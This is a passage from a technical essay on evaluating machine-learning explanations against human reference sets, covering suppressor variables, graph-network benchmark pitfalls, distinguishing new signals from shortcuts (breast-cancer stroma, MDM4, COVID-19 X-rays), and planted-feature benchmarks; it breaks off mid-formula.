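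Statisticians call x2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusual.

For a patient with z = 1 and d = 3, x1 = 4 and x2 = 3. The interventional Shapley values are 4 for x1 and −3 for x2, so the suppressor looks nearly as important as the informative feature. A removal test is consistent with this, because replacing x2 with its average of zero changes the output from 1 to 4. But a medical reference list for this disease wouldn't include age, so the explanation would score lower against that list.

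Haufe and colleagues argue that highlighting x2 misleads people. They propose that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, because people use attributions for purposes that assume such an association. A doctor who sees age highlighted may think the disease becomes more common with age. A scientist may look for a biological role that x2 doesn't have, and someone looking for a treatment may try to change x2, which would have no effect on the outcome. Likewise, a high score for gender need not mean that the model predicts different outcomes for men and women, since the model may only be using gender to remove a difference between them from another measurement.

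The problem affects most common methods. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for a similar two-feature problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and found that most of the methods they studied credited the suppressor. One exception scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example above is Var(z) for x1 and zero for x2.

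The opposing view is that an explanation should report what the model uses, and this model uses x2. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the sensitivity axiom along with integrated gradients. It requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever changing that feature alone changes the prediction. Changing x2 from 0 to 3 with x1 fixed lowers the output by 3, so a method that scored x2 at zero would violate the axiom. Janzing and colleagues (2020) also defended the interventional version of Shapley values, which credits x2. Reporting what the model uses can also help explain errors. If a clerk records a patient's age as 37 instead of 73, the prediction may be wrong, and an explanation that leaves out age would hide the reason.

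Haufe and colleagues reply that the model's output, x1 − x2 = z, is statistically independent of x2, so it is questionable to say that the model bases its decision on x2. When a patient really gets older, their baseline blood pressure rises with their age, and the prediction doesn't change.

The defenders of the axiom ask what happens if someone edits the recorded value of x2 and leaves x1 alone, while Haufe and colleagues ask what can be learned about the outcome from x2. Both points help an evaluator interpret a low agreement score. A highlighted suppressor is not evidence that the explanation is wrong about the model or that the model has learned a shortcut.

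Haufe and colleagues' criterion can rule out crediting features that together determine the outcome. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all people, independently of the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, so the criterion would rule out crediting either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) instead defines a suppressor by causal structure, as a feature connected to the outcome through a variable that both influence, as z and d both influence x1. The two genes influence the disease directly, so they aren't suppressors under this definition. But applying it requires knowing the causal structure, which people who study disease genes often don't.

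Images can contain suppressors too. A watermark that appears equally often in both classes can't predict the label, but a model may still need to detect it to cancel out its effect on the pixels underneath. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that "correcting" such a model is unnecessary and might reduce its performance. To distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, the evaluator can train a model on the highlighted features alone. A shortcut will predict the label in the collected data, whereas a pure suppressor will do no better than chance.

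Nobody knows how often suppressors explain low agreement. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Pitfalls with graph networks

Graph neural networks make predictions about things joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds. Evaluators often test explanations of these networks on artificial graphs. They generate a random graph, attach a small pattern to it, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, and make the label depend on the pattern, which then serves as the reference set. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that comparing explanations with the pattern can be unfair even though the label depends on it. Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises the pitfalls they found in *Is Task-Agnostic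 Explainable AI a Myth?*

A network may give one label by default. If every graph contains either pattern A or pattern B, the network only has to detect B and can label a graph "A" whenever B is missing. An explanation then can't find pattern A, because the network never used it. Müller, Faber, Wattenhofer and colleagues saw this in a dataset where each graph contains a house or a ring. Their model counted the nodes that belonged to a house and labelled the graph "ring" if there were fewer than five. The explanations for houses matched the reference, but those for rings gave a high score to only one of the ring's nodes.

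The pattern may also contain more evidence than the network needs. In another dataset, the task is to recognise nodes that belong to a ring attached to a branching tree. Apart from the root of the tree, only the ring's nodes have exactly two links. Müller and colleagues' model classified a node by checking whether its neighbours had two links each, which doesn't require the whole ring. A correct explanation therefore left out part of the ring and would lose points against a reference that included all of it.

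A trivial explanation can score well if the pattern is always close to the node being explained. For example, personalised PageRank doesn't use the neural network. It scores nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the starting node visits them. *GraphFramEx* found that it did best on the synthetic benchmarks. A sophisticated method may therefore be more faithful than one that scores higher.

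The remaining pitfalls concern the network. If it performs poorly, it may never have learned the pattern, and a good explanation won't highlight the pattern either. The network's design may also force it to use other parts of the graph. For example, if a network averages over a node's neighbours, the neighbours outside the pattern also change the average.

Faber and colleagues also object to removal tests on graphs. If a label applies to any graph containing pattern A or pattern B, deleting only one of them from a graph that has both doesn't change the label, as with the classifier that responds to the opacity or the marker. Deleting parts can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data. They prefer artificial data and designed three benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls. The two methods made specifically for graphs did poorly on these benchmarks, gradient-based methods had mixed results,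 and no method did well on all three.

In one of the benchmarks, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, so the reference is the shortest path between them. This reference can be ambiguous if two paths are equally short, so *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, tests explanations only on nodes with a single correct path.

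### From the results to a likely cause

In the table, R is again the reference set and H is the set of highest-scoring features. A set "matters" if deleting its features lowers the model's score much more than deleting the same number of random features.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| R doesn't differ between the labels, or a model trained on R alone is no better than chance | The reference is wrong for this task |
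| The model is no better than chance on new cases | The model hasn't learned the task, so the comparison can't test the explanation |
| R matters and H doesn't | The explanation is wrong |
| H matters, and annotators accept it as good evidence | The reference is incomplete, or the model uses legitimate evidence that the reference left out on purpose |
| H matters and predicts the label by itself, but annotators reject it | A shortcut or a new signal |
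| H matters but doesn't predict the label by itself | A suppressor, or features that predict only in combination with others |
| Neither matters alone, but deleting both lowers the score | R and H are redundant for this model |
| Deleting both changes nothing | The model uses something else or gives this label by default, so the explanation is wrong or incomplete |
| Agreement varies widely between equally accurate versions of the model | The reference names one of several equally predictive sets |

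The checks should cover individual cases as well as the average, because a model might use the marker on half of the films and the opacity on the rest. The average would then describe neither half correctly.

Several causes can produce the same row in the table. A shortcut and a new signal both predict the label in the collected data and both look wrong to annotators, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside that data. Redundancy has the same problem, because H may be a harmless substitute for R or a shortcut that happens to coincide with it. Telling a suppressor from one of two genes that cause a disease only in combination requires knowing how the features influence each other. If the score falls sharply whatever the evaluator deletes, the model may need all of the evidence or may respond badly to damaged inputs, and the deletion tests can't show whether the explanation is at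 fault.

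## Deciding whether an unlisted feature is a new signal or a shortcut

An agreement score counts both shortcuts and legitimate new signals as errors. A reference made from current knowledge therefore penalises models for using new, legitimate signals, as Covert and Lee note briefly in their lecture.

To state this precisely, let E be the k features with the highest attributions, R the reference set, and T the features that truly predict the outcome wherever people will use the model. Precision at k is then

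|E ∩ R| / k.

If a feature in T is missing from R, it lowers this score by the same amount whether it is a real signal or has nothing to do with the disease. When the explanation is faithful and the model uses only legitimate evidence, the score therefore measures how much of that evidence was already known. A model that relies on ten textbook genes scores 1, while one that relies on three textbook genes and seven real discoveries scores 0.3.

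### Two models and one gene list

Suppose two models predict from gene expression whether a patient's cancer will return. With invented numbers, they compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed genes in the top ten | 6 | 3 |
| AUC on new patients from the same hospital | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| AUC in a cohort from another country | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Model A has twice the agreement score, so anyone who chooses by agreement will choose the model that works worse on other patients.

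However, B's better performance abroad doesn't prove that its seven unlisted genes are real signals, because B may make better use of the three listed ones. To find out, the evaluator can retrain B without the seven genes and test it in the outside cohort again. If the AUC falls to 0.70, the advantage came from the unlisted genes, though some of the seven could still be noise. If it stays at 0.78, the remaining genes can replace whatever the unlisted ones contributed.

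### Correcting for an incomplete list

If the evaluator knows roughly how incomplete the list is, a simple correction is available. Suppose the list contains a random fraction c of the relevant genes and no irrelevant ones. If t of the top k genes are relevant, about ct of them will be on the list, so

observed precision ≈ c × true precision.

Model B has an observed precision of 0.3. If the list contains half of the relevant genes, B's true precision is about 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so about three of its seven unlisted genes are probably relevant too.

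The estimate is rough with only ten genes. If exactly six of B's genes were relevant and each had an even chance of being on the list, the list would include two, three or four of them in 78% of cases, giving a corrected precision of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

Real lists also contain mistakes. If an irrelevant gene has a probability f of being on the list, then

true precision ≈ (observed precision − f) / (c − f).

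With f = 0.1, the estimate for model B falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Applying the first correction to model A gives 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, but precision cannot exceed 1. The result could be luck, since if all ten of A's genes were relevant, six or more would be on the list in 38% of cases. It could also mean that the list covers A's genes unusually well, because scientists study famous genes first and a list is therefore not a random sample of the relevant genes.

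Suppose half of the relevant genes are famous and half are obscure, and that the list contains 90% of the famous ones but only 10% of the obscure ones. It still contains half of the relevant genes overall. Now suppose the two models' top tens look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous relevant genes | 7 | 3 |
| Obscure relevant genes | 0 | 4 |
| Irrelevant genes | 3 | 3 |
| Expected number on the list | 6.3 | 3.1 |
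| True precision | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Corrected precision, with c = 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.62 |

The models are equally good, but the correction makes A look impossibly good and B slightly worse than it is. For each model, c should be the chance that the list contains the relevant genes that model uses, which is 0.90 for A and 0.44 for B. Dividing both scores by the same c also can't change which one is higher, so the correction can't make a comparison between models fair, though it can help someone interpret a single score.

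Estimating c is also difficult. One way is to compile a second list independently and see how much of it the first list contains. If 50 of the second list's 100 genes are on the first, the estimate of c is about 0.5. But two teams who read the same literature will both find the well-known genes, so this method usually makes the first list look more complete than it is.

### Stromal features in breast cancer

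Pathologists grade a breast tumour mainly by its cancer cells, checking whether they form tubes, how irregular their nuclei are and how many are dividing. If an evaluator asked them to outline the parts of a microscope image that matter for survival, they would probably outline cancer cells.

In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) used a system called C-Path to measure 6,642 features of the cancer cells and of the stroma, the tissue between them. They built a model to predict survival using images from 248 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then tested it on 328 patients from Vancouver. The model's score was associated with survival in both groups, independently of clinical, pathological and molecular factors. Three stromal features were more strongly associated with survival than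 the cancer-cell features were.

Beck said in The Stanford Daily's *Algorithm predicts patient outcome* (2011) that a model with only stromal features predicted better than one with only cancer-cell features, and as well as one with both. A reference set limited to cancer-cell features would therefore have counted the most useful features as mistakes.

The Vancouver result is good evidence that the link between stroma and survival isn't a quirk of one hospital. It doesn't show that the stroma affects survival, since a dangerous tumour may change the tissue around it, but a marker can be useful for prediction either way.

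Later studies support a role for the stroma, though they measured different things. Millar, Browne and colleagues (2020), in *Tumour Stroma Ratio Assessment Using Digital Image Analysis Predicts Survival*, found that the ratio of tumour to stroma predicts survival in two kinds of breast cancer. *Histological scoring of immune and stromal features* links such features to distant metastasis in patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* presents activated stroma as a marker of metastasis that doesn't depend on molecular subtype, but calls for prospective studies.

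Evidence from gene expression is weaker than it looks. *Identification of Prognostic Molecular Features in the Reactive Stroma* used stromal genes to divide 295 patients with early breast cancer into two groups with clearly different survival. But those patients also came from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, so many of them were probably the same people. Venet and colleagues also found that most large random sets of genes are associated with breast-cancer survival.

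### Knee pain that standard grades don't explain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis by features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Some patients have much more pain than their grade suggests, and this is especially common among Black patients in the United States. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the grades miss.

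In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and other patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The researchers conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the standard grades don't include. Training the network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for learning these features.

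This confirmation is less complete than the one for breast cancer. The network's success suggests that the films contain more information about pain than the grades do, but it doesn't identify a lesion that a surgeon could look for or a biologist study.

The information also might not all come from the joint. The X-rays were from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study that recruited patients at several hospitals. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on X-rays from the same study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. These habits are unlikely to be visible in the knee itself, so the networks presumably picked up traces of the hospital, the equipment or the patient's background. A network that predicts pain could do the same.

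Comparing a patient's two knees is a good way to reduce this problem. Both knees belong to the same person and are usually X-rayed on the same machine, so a network that correctly picks the more painful knee is probably using something in the knee.

### MDM4 in prostate cancer

The evidence for MDM4 includes laboratory experiments. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built P-NET, a neural network whose connections follow known biological pathways. They trained it on mutations and changes in gene copy number to distinguish 680 primary prostate tumours from 333 advanced ones that resist hormone treatment. In two outside cohorts, it correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours.

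Patients whose primary tumours P-NET had wrongly classified as advanced were more likely to show signs of recurrence in later blood tests. The network had apparently learned something about tumour aggressiveness that the label "primary" doesn't record.

DeepLIFT gave high scores to AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, which were already known drivers of prostate cancer. It also gave a high score to MDM4, whose role in treatment resistance was much less clear. Whether MDM4 counts as a new signal depends on which reference list is used. A list for treatment-resistant prostate cancer probably wouldn't include it, but a general list of cancer genes might well, because biologists already knew that MDM4 blocks p53, the tumour-suppressing protein that TP53 encodes.

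Elmarakeby and colleagues followed up in several ways:

- Extra copies of MDM4 were more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones. This helps explain why the network used the gene, but it isn't independent confirmation if the comparison uses the same tumours.
- In a screen of 17,255 gene sequences, prostate cancer cells that overproduced MDM4 were more resistant to the drug enzalutamide.
- Disabling MDM4 with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, slowed the growth of cancer cells.
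- A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as one would expect if MDM4 acts through p53.

The screen and the CRISPR experiment are the best evidence, since both changed MDM4 and measured what happened. But the screen used LNCaP cells, and the CRISPR experiment used four cell lines descended from LNCaP, so both relied on cells that came from a single patient. The drug also blocks MDM2, a related protein that acts on p53 too, so its effect may not be due to MDM4. The CRISPR experiment had no comparison with low-ranked genes, so it supports MDM4's high rank but doesn't show that P-NET's ranking is good in general.

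Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, checked P-NET's ranking of genes. P-NET's pathways connect some genes to much more of the network than others, and this alone can give a gene a high score. They retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights, and also trained it on shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing real about cancer. They compared each gene's scores under the real and shuffled labels.

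In P-NET, AR and the unlisted gene MDM4 scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, but TP53 scored lower. An agreement score would have counted TP53 in P-NET's favour and MDM4 against it. TP53 surely matters in prostate cancer, but its high score in P-NET came mostly from its place in the network.

The correction also made the scores more specific to each cancer. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on four other sets of patients, each with a different cancer, the uncorrected scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers. After the correction, they fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. A model's scores could therefore agree quite well with a general list of cancer genes because of how the model was built, regardless of what it learned about a particular cancer.

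The P-NET group has since reported in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* that a separate reusability study supported the model's robustness. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* still describes MDM4 as a potential treatment target. The laboratory results made MDM4 a better candidate, but they haven't established that blocking it helps patients.

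### AKR1C3 and drug resistance

ProteinTalks is a similar case that uses protein data. In *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected over 38 million protein measurements from breast cancer cells disturbed by treatments. They trained a model on these data to predict, among other things, whether a drug will work, and used explanations of the model to look for proteins associated with resistance.

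*Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers used SHAP to identify the protein AKR1C3, then tested it with siRNA, short pieces of RNA that stop a cell from making most of a chosen protein. The result supported AKR1C3's proposed role in resistance. The siRNA experiment tests the protein directly, whereas a high SHAP value could also come from a protein that merely rises and falls with the real cause. Li and colleagues therefore treat the SHAP value as a useful source of a hypothesis and the siRNA result as the evidence.

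AKR1C3 was already known, though. *Discovery of an Aldo-Keto reductase 1C3 (AKR1C3) degrader* cites earlier research showing that the protein contributes to resistance against many chemotherapy drugs. An evaluator might have counted AKR1C3 as an error using a list of breast-cancer genes, but could have counted it as a hit using a list of drug-resistance genes. The finding is better evidence that a narrow list can miss relevant features than that the model discovered something new.

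Li and colleagues still call ProteinTalks a proof of principle. It has influenced the choice of an experiment, but much more work would be needed to reach a treatment.

### COVID-19 classifiers and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive and negative X-rays often came from different collections, which created the same kind of shortcut as in the pneumonia X-rays.

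DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained such networks. The AUC was about 0.99 on new films from the same collections but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on films from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the film, the position of the shoulders and the letters that mark left and right, as well as parts of the lungs.

The researchers then used a second kind of network to redraw films to look more like those of the opposite class. The markers and the brightness around the edges changed in the redrawn films, which supports the heatmaps. Some changes were inside the lungs, so the classifiers had probably learned some real signs of disease as well.

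These heatmaps would have scored low against a radiologist's outline of the lungs, and that would have been a correct warning, since the letter "R" in the corner was clearly not an undiscovered symptom of COVID-19. But for MDM4, a low score would have been misleading.

### Testing an unlisted feature

The five main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a new site, removal of the feature, expert review, later discoveries and a laboratory experiment. The order isn't strict, since a large study in several countries may provide stronger evidence than a small experiment on one cell line.

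Testing the model at a new site or on a new cohort can reveal a shortcut, because a feature that only identifies a hospital should stop being useful at a hospital the model has never seen. Such tests showed that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts, while the stromal features remained predictive in the Vancouver cohort.

However, a model can pass if both places have the same shortcut. For example, a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs may do well in both Boston and Berlin. Failure doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut either, because the new hospital may have different patients or measure gene expression with a different machine. And since the test measures the performance of the whole model, a model that uses one real signal can pass even if it also uses several shortcuts.

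**Removal or editing.** Deleting or editing a single feature shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether the feature is legitimate. Retraining the model without the feature can help to settle this if the evaluator also tests it at a new site. Suppose the AUCs are

| | With the feature | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, same hospital | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Shortcut, new hospital | 0.72 | 0.77 |
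| New signal, same hospital | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| New signal, new hospital | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Results at the original hospital are the same whether the feature is a signal or a shortcut. At the new hospital, removing the feature improves performance if it is a shortcut and reduces it if it is a signal. The test can miss a real signal that is redundant with another feature, and it can't detect a shortcut that both hospitals share.

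Experts can review unlisted features without seeing the score, as annotators do. It helps to ask them whether each feature is good evidence and whether it could result from how the data were collected. A radiographer may know that one hospital uses a particular marker, and a laboratory scientist may know that the expression of some genes changes when a sample sits too long before freezing.

Experts are therefore better at recognising shortcuts than new signals. They may reject a real signal because it contradicts what they learned, or accept a false one because they can think of a mechanism for it. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent either mistake.

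The evaluator can also use a list frozen at a past date and check whether researchers later added the unlisted features that the model ranks highly. Suppose a list from the end of 2015 leaves out 19,900 genes, and researchers add 200 of these over the next ten years. A model trained only on data from before 2016 ranks all the genes, and five of its top 50 unlisted genes are among the 200. A random choice of 50 unlisted genes would contain 50 × 200 / 19,900 ≈ 0.5 of the 200 on average, so the model found about ten times as many as expected by chance.

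Freezing the list makes it possible to measure some new signals instead of penalizing them, since the model gets credit for genes added to the list after it ranked them. The test can also cover thousands of genes at once. Covert and Lee note that it is difficult to check at scale whether explanations lead to biological hypotheses that researchers later verify. A frozen list is one of the few practical ways to try.

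All other information the model uses must have the same cutoff date. P-NET, for example, has a pathway database built into its structure, so a fair test would need the 2015 version of that database. A model trained on scientific papers would need to be trained only on papers published by that date.

Even then, later research is an imperfect check. Because it is biased towards well-studied genes, a model that ranks those genes highly will tend to appear to have predicted later findings, unless the evaluator compares its choices with genes that had about as many publications in 2015. Later studies may also have used the same patients as the model, so an error in those patients' data could affect both. And a gene may remain unconfirmed after ten years because nobody has tested it.

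In a laboratory intervention, the experimenter changes the gene or protein and observes whether the cells respond as predicted. If reducing AKR1C3 makes resistant cells sensitive to a drug again, a quirk in how hospitals collected their data can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues ask for more than a single positive result. The effect should have the predicted direction, and the explanation should change with the cell type but not with small changes to irrelevant features. A different type of measurement should also be able to prove the explanation wrong. They recommend moving from cell lines to organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs) and tissue when the claim concerns more than single cells.

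They also consider the evidence stronger when a model's predictions, chosen before the experiment, turn out right unusually often. Suppose a laboratory disables 20 high-ranked unlisted genes and 20 random ones, and finds that eight of the first group but only two of the second affect the response to a drug. That would support the ranking as a whole, whereas a single success with a gene chosen from a long list of candidates is mainly evidence for that gene.

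A positive experimental result can't rule out that the gene behaves differently in patients, or that the model used it for some other reason. A negative result doesn't show that the gene is a shortcut, because a protein that the body produces in response to a tumour could be an excellent warning sign even if removing it has no effect on the tumour. Many features can't practically be tested by experiment. For example, nobody can swap the stroma around a patient's tumour to see whether she lives longer.

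### Training models to match a reference

Some developers use human references during training, so that disagreement changes the model as well as its score. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × g_nd)².

Here A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, g_nd measures how strongly the model's output responds to that feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method helped when a misleading patch was planted in images of handwritten digits and marked as irrelevant. But if a developer marks everything outside the reference as irrelevant, model B loses all seven of its unlisted genes, including any real discoveries. Evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing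 Poor Generalization* (Viviano et al., 2021) found that training with experts' outlines could improve performance on data from a different source, but that models whose heatmaps moved closer to the outlines didn't reliably improve more. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that directing a model's attention towards human rationales could help on texts from a new domain, but the benefit varied by task and type of model. It is safer to mark only features that people have good reason to consider artefacts, such as the letters in the corner of an X-ray.

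## Building a reference from features the model is known to use

An experimenter can insert a feature into the data and train a model that has to use it, rather than asking people which features matter. The inserted feature is the reference set. Nobody has to recognise it as evidence, so a model isn't penalised for finding something that doctors or databases have missed. The two meanings of importance also coincide, because the inserted feature both predicts the label and affects the model's output. The main difficulty is making sure that the model uses it.

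### Replacing the labels and adding a mark

If every X-ray that shows cancer has a small watermark, a network might use the watermark, the tumour or both, so neither can safely serve as the reference. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this by making the tumour useless first. For two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise swap it for the other label.
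2. Alter the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now labelled positive.
3. Train a model on the altered images and new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images made in the same way, and test explanations only if the accuracy is higher than the original content of the images allows.

The limit in step 4 follows from step 1. A model that could read the original label perfectly would match the new label with probability r, or 1 − r if it always gave the opposite answer. Without the watermark, then,

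expected accuracy ≤ max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin flips and the limit is 50%. A model that reaches 95% must be using the watermark, unless it was extremely lucky. If p* is the limit and N the number of test images, the probability that a model without the watermark reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

Σ_{n=⌊pN⌋}^{N} C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)^{N−n}.

For 200 test images, a limit of 50% and an accuracy of 95%, this is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

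The score is the share of attribution inside the altered region F, this time with absolute values so that negative attributions count too: Σ_{j in F} |e_j| / Σ_j |e_j|.

An accurate model here gets almost all of its information from F, so the share should be close to 1 whatever the size of F. With a radiologist's outline, there is no particular share that a correct explanation should reach.

F has to include every place where a mark could appear, because a network may give one label by default, as some graph networks do. For example, positive images might have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom. The network could then label an image negative whenever the top is empty. A correct explanation would highlight the empty top edge, but an evaluator who accepted only the bottom watermark would reject it. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the regions for all possible marks.

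### Results on birds and beer reviews

For images, Zhou and colleagues used pairs of easily confused bird species. They set r to 0.5 and altered the positive images in one of five ways: blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. Of 100 networks, they used only the 70 with a test accuracy above 95%.

None of the five attribution methods consistently had a share close to 1. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. That is an enrichment of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for a perfect explanation. A reader who trusted such a map would think almost a third of the evidence came from parts of the image that couldn't predict the label.

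The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This is a serious weakness when looking for shortcuts, because a network that labels every unmarked film "healthy" relies on the marker for those films too. Making the alteration more visible consistently helped only SHAP with watermarks. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share rose only slightly or erratically as the network became more accurate during training, although a more accurate network must rely more on the alteration.

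These results are several years old and cover one type of network, but they show that a method can fail even when the reference is right and the model has passed an accuracy check, so neither caused the failure.

Zhou and colleagues also tried values of r above 0.5, where the bird itself predicts the label to some extent. To decide how much credit the alteration M should then get, they applied Shapley values to accuracy. If a(S) is the accuracy available from features S, and O stands for the rest of the image,

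v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M and O) − a(O)].

Guessing gives a(∅) = 0.5, and the rest of the image gives a(O) ≤ r. For a perfect classifier, a(M) = a(M and O) = 1, so v(M) ≥ ½ (1.5 − r). The two Shapley values add up to ½, so the alteration's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. Many of the heatmaps fell outside this range.

The evidence at r = 1 is weaker because the bird alone is enough for perfect accuracy, so a network might ignore the watermark altogether. The formula would still give the watermark at least half of the credit, because a(M) depends on what the watermark reveals about the label, not on whether the network uses it. This is the observational way of hiding features, which also gave BMI credit in a model that didn't use it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has an odd consequence here and leave open whether it is reasonable. The results with r =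 0.5 don't have this problem.

For text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it clearly used the articles. Its attention mechanism weights the words before combining them, and people often read these weights as importance scores. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

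A likely reason is that the network blends each word with its neighbours before it computes the weights. Attention on "beer" may therefore carry information about the word "the" before it. The network could be working well even though its attention weights don't show which words its output depends on.

In another version, only the articles in the first half of the review predicted the label, while those in the second half were all the same randomly chosen word. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A single training run could therefore have supported almost any conclusion about attention. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models selected almost only articles, but some were uninformative, which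 would mislead a reader about what the classifier used.

In a similar test, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words in texts and found that some popular attribution methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts.

### Models that ignore the planted feature

Randomising the labels is useful because a model may not use a planted feature, even a strong one, as two earlier datasets show.

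Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 images in total. They then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

They did check what the networks used, by removing the object or the scene from the images. The object network was right 91.1% of the time on the full images, 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, and 9.7% when the object was missing. The scene network was right 94.0% of the time on the full images, 95.5% without the objects, and 9.8% with only the objects. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so each network seems to have relied almost entirely on the part of the image it was trained to classify.

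Yang and Kim also specify only how attributions should compare, not what the correct attribution is. They expect a method to give the dog a higher score for the object network than for the scene network. For the scene network, they also expect the region to score lower when it contains the dog than when it shows the scenery that the dog covers. Their third test checks whether the explanation stays about the same when they add a dog-like pattern optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged. The methods' ranking depended on which of the three tests they used.

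The design is less reliable when the object predicts the scene. In one version, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every bamboo forest image and no others, so the dog perfectly predicted the scene. The network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. The dog helped, but the network could usually recognise the scene from the bamboo alone. An evaluator who expected the heatmap to be mainly on the dog would have marked down many correct explanations.

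Zhou and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that a network that can predict the label from the background does not need the object. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. They found that a network could do well from the background alone and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so highlighting the animal could be correct.

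Checks that cut something out of an image can also leave information about it behind, since a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. As in other deletion tests, the model may perform poorly because the image is unnatural. Random labels avoid both problems because the accuracy limit applies to normal test images and holds for any model.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a network whose weights were set by hand instead of learned through training. This removes the doubt about which features the network uses, but a hand-designed network may have little in common with a trained one.

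### Inserted variants in a model of height

Planted features are particularly attractive in genetics, where the usual reference is a list from the literature. Nothing has been published about an invented variant, so the popularity of well-studied genes can't affect the result.

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from the DNA of about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The inputs were more than half a million variants, places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter.

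Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants to the real ones, 100 of each type:

- additive, where each copy changes height by about the same amount;
- dominant, where one copy has the same effect as two;
- recessive, where only people with two copies differ;
- interacting, where neither variant in a pair is related to height by itself but the combination is.

They couldn't change anyone's height, so they worked backwards from it. For a variant with a target correlation ρ, they computed

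z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × e,

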